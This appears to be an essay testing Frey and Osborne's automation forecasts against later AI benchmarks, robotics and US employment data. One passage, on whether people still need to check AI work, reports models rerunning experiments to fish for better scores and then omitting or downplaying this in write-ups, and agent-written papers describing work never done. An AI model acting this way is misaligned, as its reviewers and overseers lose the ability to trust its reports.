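The original reason for the bottleneck has clearly weakened. Recovering after dropping an object was one of the problems that held robots back in 2013, and Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas can now do it. Atlas runs on a single model that takes in vision, language and a sense of its own body, and needs no separate training for each task. Broady and colleagues also describe a four-legged robot that plays badminton, and cameras that give robots depth perception so they can pick up items in changing surroundings.

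A low rate of serious errors over months of ordinary work around people would be evidence against Osborne's 2023 argument about errors. Demonstrations show that a robot can do a task, but not how often it fails or what happens when it does, which a care home would need to know. Dexterity also remains an open research problem, and the US National Science Foundation funds a centre to work on it.

Driving comes closest to a counterexample. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020, so at least some people will trust a machine whose mistakes can kill. But Waymo began in a limited area it had mapped in detail, which fits Osborne's expectation that firms would start where engineers can simplify the surroundings. The service is also older than GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about generative AI, the subject of the 2023 claim.

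### Does a person still have to check?

Frey and Osborne thought that hallucinations would keep a human in the loop. Models that reliably did professional work without review would count against this. Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt without help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

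*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the models were best at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret results. Epoch tested newer models in November, and again none met its standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, but the result fits "not yet an automation technology" quite well three years later.

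The reason for checking has changed, however. Mollick finds that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. A more worrying problem is that models misreport their own work. In Epoch's training-method test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. In Welleck's experiment, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A reviewer who reads only the finished paper could easily miss these problems.

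The reviewer may not always have to be human. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents produced few new ideas but checked work reliably when they could run the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Firms may be able to drop the human check on correctness for work that a program can verify, such as the Riemann proof, long before they can drop it for other work.

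### Faster progress than expected

Frey and Osborne's forecast of no early breakthrough rested on limits to data, chips and energy. A clear acceleration in progress would count against it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one scale, gives a rough measure. These are some of the models that held the highest score when they came out:

| Release | Model | Score |
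|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The forecast looked right for the first few months, since the top score barely moved in the year after GPT-4. Then, on 12 September 2024, just under a year after the Oxford Internet Institute announced the working paper, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At the slower pace, it would have reached only about 146 by November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend.

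The 2023 article's forecast looks poor whether or not reasoning models count as a "major breakthrough". If they do, the breakthrough came much sooner than expected. Otherwise, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without one, and the bottlenecks were less solid than the article implied.

Some of the reappraisal's premises were right. Growth in computing did slow. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At the slower rate, the capacity added still doubles every nine months, much faster than Moore's law, because companies can buy more chips as well as better ones. The data shortage mattered less than expected because models that learn from checked answers don't need new human-written text for each lesson. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price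 of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Lower prices don't mean that the largest models use less energy to train.

The index probably overstates progress in everyday work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to consist of easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models for them. The evaluation group METR also finds, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve rapidly. Still, a rise of almost 50 points since GPT-4 is too large to attribute to favourable tests, especially given the results in mathematics.

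The jump after September 2024 partly supports Frey's view that AI needed new ideas more than further scaling, because it came with a new kind of training. But reasoning models are still language models, and Frey told the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2026 that it was "far from clear" that the future of AI lay in large language models. His main worry was that AI fails in unfamiliar situations. He gave the example of amateurs who beat the best Go programs fairly easily by steering them into positions that would not have appeared in their training.

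*Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy game released in 2026, offers a rough test of that worry because models had less information about it than about the original. When Epoch had models play it, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, Mantell and Stewart report, while top human players win about 95%. Astra can evidently handle a game it has seen little of, though far less well than skilled people can.

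## What did the two papers get right and wrong about jobs?

The occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk in 2013 have since done somewhat worse than the rest, but an older and simpler classification of jobs predicts employment better. Frey and Osborne also expected automation to hit low-paid workers first, but language models have proved most useful in work such as writing, programming and sales. Their 2023 view that generative AI would not cause widespread job losses has held up so far. Their idea that it would open jobs to newcomers looks weaker, because employment of young people in the most exposed occupations has fallen.

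### Estimate or forecast?

"Our study wasn't even a prediction," Osborne and Frey wrote in their 2018 reply to critics. They called the 47% an estimate of exposure and added that it didn't indicate how fast automation would happen. It is fair to say the 47% wasn't a prediction, since in 2013 they had made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But it isn't fair to say they left out pace, because they had also given a rough timeline, writing that machines could take over the high-risk jobs "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two".

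Frey and Osborne did not forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear, though many critics read the number that way. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), an article from a US technology policy institute, treats it as a forecast of jobs eliminated within 20 years, and cites against it the 16 million jobs the US economy had added since 2013. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics review published the same year also describes a forecast of a 47% fall in the total number of jobs. Total employment would be the wrong measure for judging the estimate anyway, because displaced workers can move to other jobs. Agriculture employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, as Osborne and Frey pointed out, and most people still have work.

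Frey and Osborne predicted that high-risk occupations would lose jobs relative to the others, and that low-paid workers would be affected first. Both predictions can be tested. Their claim about technical feasibility is much harder to score, because they held that nobody can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable until someone has computerised it. An occupation that keeps its workers therefore cannot refute a high probability unless "a decade or two" counts as a deadline, which would fall in 2033 at the latest.

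The idea of two waves of automation separated by a plateau deserves less weight. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, argue that this pattern is probably an artefact of the method. The experts had labelled about half of the 70 occupations automatable, and a classifier of this type then pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1. The gap in the middle shows how confident the classifier was, which has no obvious connection with when the jobs will be automated.

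### Did high-risk occupations fall behind?

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, compared the 2013 probabilities with what happened to 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They gave larger occupations more weight and estimated:

growth_i = a + b × p_i + error_i

Here growth_i is the percentage change in employment in occupation i, and p_i is its 2013 probability of computerisation. The estimate of b was −6.6, so an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0. The estimate is statistically significant and in the expected direction, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth. High-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7%, compared with 11% for the rest.

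The economists then added the older classification by Autor, Levy and Murnane, which sorts jobs into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. The estimate of b shrank to −2.7, with a standard error of 2.85, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The four categories alone explained 8.2% of the variation, and adding the 2013 probabilities raised this to 8.4%. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three categories grew by 11% or 12%. The 2013 ranking had some predictive power largely because it repeats this distinction. It put 81% of routine cognitive workers in high-risk occupations, compared with 12% of non-routine cognitive workers.

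This is a problem for Frey and Osborne, who started from the claim that the routine distinction no longer captured what machines could do. Their ranking departed from that distinction for jobs such as driving, but those differences had not yet shown up in employment. Five years is a short test of technology that mostly wasn't on sale in 2013, so the result doesn't rule out that they were early.

Coelli and Borland attribute part of the weakness to the labels. The experts labelled accountants and auditors automatable, although O*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The experts also had to assume that big data was available, but in many jobs collecting the data is a large part of the work. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that they labelled automatable, 12 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information".

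Frey and Osborne had argued that the perception and manipulation bottleneck protects jobs, but the same analysis found that their automation probabilities rise with manual dexterity, finger dexterity and cramped work spaces. Actual employment fits the argument better than it fits the probabilities. Between 2013 and 2018, the occupations that needed the least perception and manipulation grew about 6 points less than those in the middle third. Those that needed the most also grew slightly less than the middle third, but that difference could easily be chance. The model rated personal care aides high-risk, but their number nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

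Evidence from Ireland points the same way. In *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), a paper from Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, almost 40% of the "fully automatable" occupations grew, and the average change was −2%. Occupations that the experts labelled not automatable generally did better. The paper's summary instead describes the "fully automatable" occupations as growing by almost 40% in five years. Cedefop measured each occupation's share of employment, which can fall even when the number of jobs rises. Its categories are also broad; sheet metal workers, for example, represent all metal and machinery trades.

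The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked for a sudden acceleration in job losses and did not find one. It followed 27 occupations that writers on automation often cite. Ten of them, including truck drivers and fast-food workers, had little exposure to earlier computing, so any decline would probably reflect newer AI and robots. Employment in those ten grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, twice the rate of all jobs. Employment in the other 17 grew by 2.7%. This is a weak test of the 2013 ranking because the 27 include surgeons and lawyers, whom Frey and Osborne considered safe.

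The most recent test covers 2019 to 2024. Broady and colleagues at the Chicago Fed matched 70 occupations to their 2013 automation probabilities and reported the average change in employment for each risk group. The medians below are calculated from their list of occupations.

| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Average change | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
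| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

Low-risk occupations did best, but by much less than the averages suggest, and half of them shrank. The averages count every occupation equally, so a few extreme cases move them a lot. Employment of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average. Employment of prosthodontists, dentists who fit crowns and dentures, rose by 55%, which lifted the low-risk average.

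The sample has other problems. Broady and colleagues took occupations from the two ends of a different index, which measures how useful AI is in each job, so most ordinary occupations are missing. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period, and employment in the jobs where AI is least useful dropped by 9.5% in 2020 for reasons unrelated to language models.

The 2013 ranking was most clearly right about telemarketers. Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.99 probability of automation, and the number of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024. But it had also fallen by 37% between 1999 and 2009 and by 51% in the decade to 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The decline began long before large language models existed, although it has since sped up.

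### Language models reached different workers first

Frey and Osborne expected the low-paid workers whom computers replaced to move into tasks that need creative and social intelligence. They wrote that workers would have to acquire creative and social skills to "win the race". That advice depended on machines being slow to acquire the same skills.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, measured where a language model was actually useful. They took 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and used another model to match each one to work activities in O*NET. Each occupation then got an "AI applicability score":

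a_i = Σ_j 1[f_j ≥ 0.0005] × c_j × s_j × w_ij

The sum runs over the activities j that make up occupation i. The first term is 1 if an activity accounts for at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate c_j is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the task, s_j is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w_ij is the activity's importance in the occupation. The researchers calculated one score for what users were trying to do and another for what Copilot did, then averaged the two.

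People regularly used Copilot for activities that made up 98% of the job of interpreters and translators. Copilot completed 86% of the tasks, and its scope was at least moderate in 57% of conversations. Multiplying the three gives about 0.48, close to the actual score of 0.49. The table compares some of these scores with the 2013 probabilities, using the figures that Broady and colleagues matched.

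| Occupation | 2013 probability | AI applicability | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 0.45 | +4% |

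Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI applicability, unlike the 2013 probabilities, has almost no relationship with pay, with a correlation of 0.13 after weighting occupations by size. Earlier measures of exposure to language models had shown a strong positive correlation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares several such measures and finds the highest exposure in business and finance, computing and education. It also puts sales and office support near the top, and Frey and Osborne had flagged both. They were right about clerks and sales staff, but wrong to think that well-paid work would not be exposed until much later.

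A chatbot's logs are evidence against the order of events that the 2013 study predicted, but they can't show whether robots will eventually replace manual workers such as roofers. A high score also doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. In the Chicago Fed data, employment grew 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations with the highest scores and fell about 1% in those with the lowest. But that period includes only two years of ChatGPT, and employment in the high-scoring group fell slightly in the second.

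### Easier work, fewer openings

Frey and Osborne's 2023 forecast that less skilled workers would gain the most has experimental support. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites research in which an AI assistant raised productivity much more for novices and less skilled workers than for experienced ones. The researchers thought the assistant passed on the best workers' practices. This is a better explanation than Frey and Osborne's claim that a model writes like the average of the internet. It also suggests that novices can get well past average.

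Pay for writers has fallen, as Frey and Osborne expected, but possibly because clients are replacing writers with AI models rather than because newcomers are competing with them. Competition from newcomers should increase the amount of writing work as it gets cheaper, whereas replacement should reduce both work and pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of an online freelance platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. This looks more like replacement, though four months on one platform is thin evidence.

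Translators seem to fit the same pattern. Their number grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected another 20% growth by 2029. Instead, their number fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while their average pay rose by 14%, compared with 21% across the moderate-risk group. The recent figures leave out the self-employed, so some of the fall may be translators going freelance. The 2013 model gave translators only a 0.38 probability of automation. Frey's 2023 rule, that AI can potentially automate any work people can do remotely, fits them much better.

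The forecast does worst on young employees. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports the latest results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from the US payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the least exposed. That is a 19% fall relative to the least exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall. The losses were confined to occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it to assist their own work, employment held steady or grew, and experienced workers got the gains.

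Hiring data show a similar pattern. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum's study of job postings, in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023.

Researchers still dispute how much of this AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the main objection in its title. If exposed occupations were already in decline, a comparison that starts in November 2022 counts part of an older trend as an effect of AI. Comparing young and older workers in the same occupation only partly solves this, because firms that want to shrink for any reason usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young workers most. National studies from Denmark and the United States, which the *International AI Safety Report* also covers, find no discernible link between AI and overall employment. That is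 consistent with the 2023 expectation of no widespread displacement, but also with serious losses in a small group.

Exposure alone doesn't explain why the youngest workers would suffer most. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores jobs by how feasible it would be to use reinforcement learning to train AI to do their tasks. Entry-level jobs average 37.0 and mid-level jobs 42.9, so mid-career workers would be in more danger if exposure were all that mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers have tacit knowledge, learned on the job and never written down, which a model can't easily replace.

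The gains to novices and the fall in junior hiring can both be real, because the experiments measure novices who already have a job. If AI lets three juniors do the work of four, an employer has less reason to hire a fourth. Frey's comparison with Uber overlooks this hiring decision. A beginner with a language model can start offering freelance articles much as a new driver can join Uber, but a salaried job still requires somebody to hire them.

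Competition for those jobs has increased, though not mainly from the less skilled newcomers Frey and Osborne had in mind. *The Capability Transfer* also reports figures from the jobs site Indeed. US entry-level postings were down 7.5% on the year in May 2026. People with more than ten years' experience sent in 30% of the applications, more than any other group.
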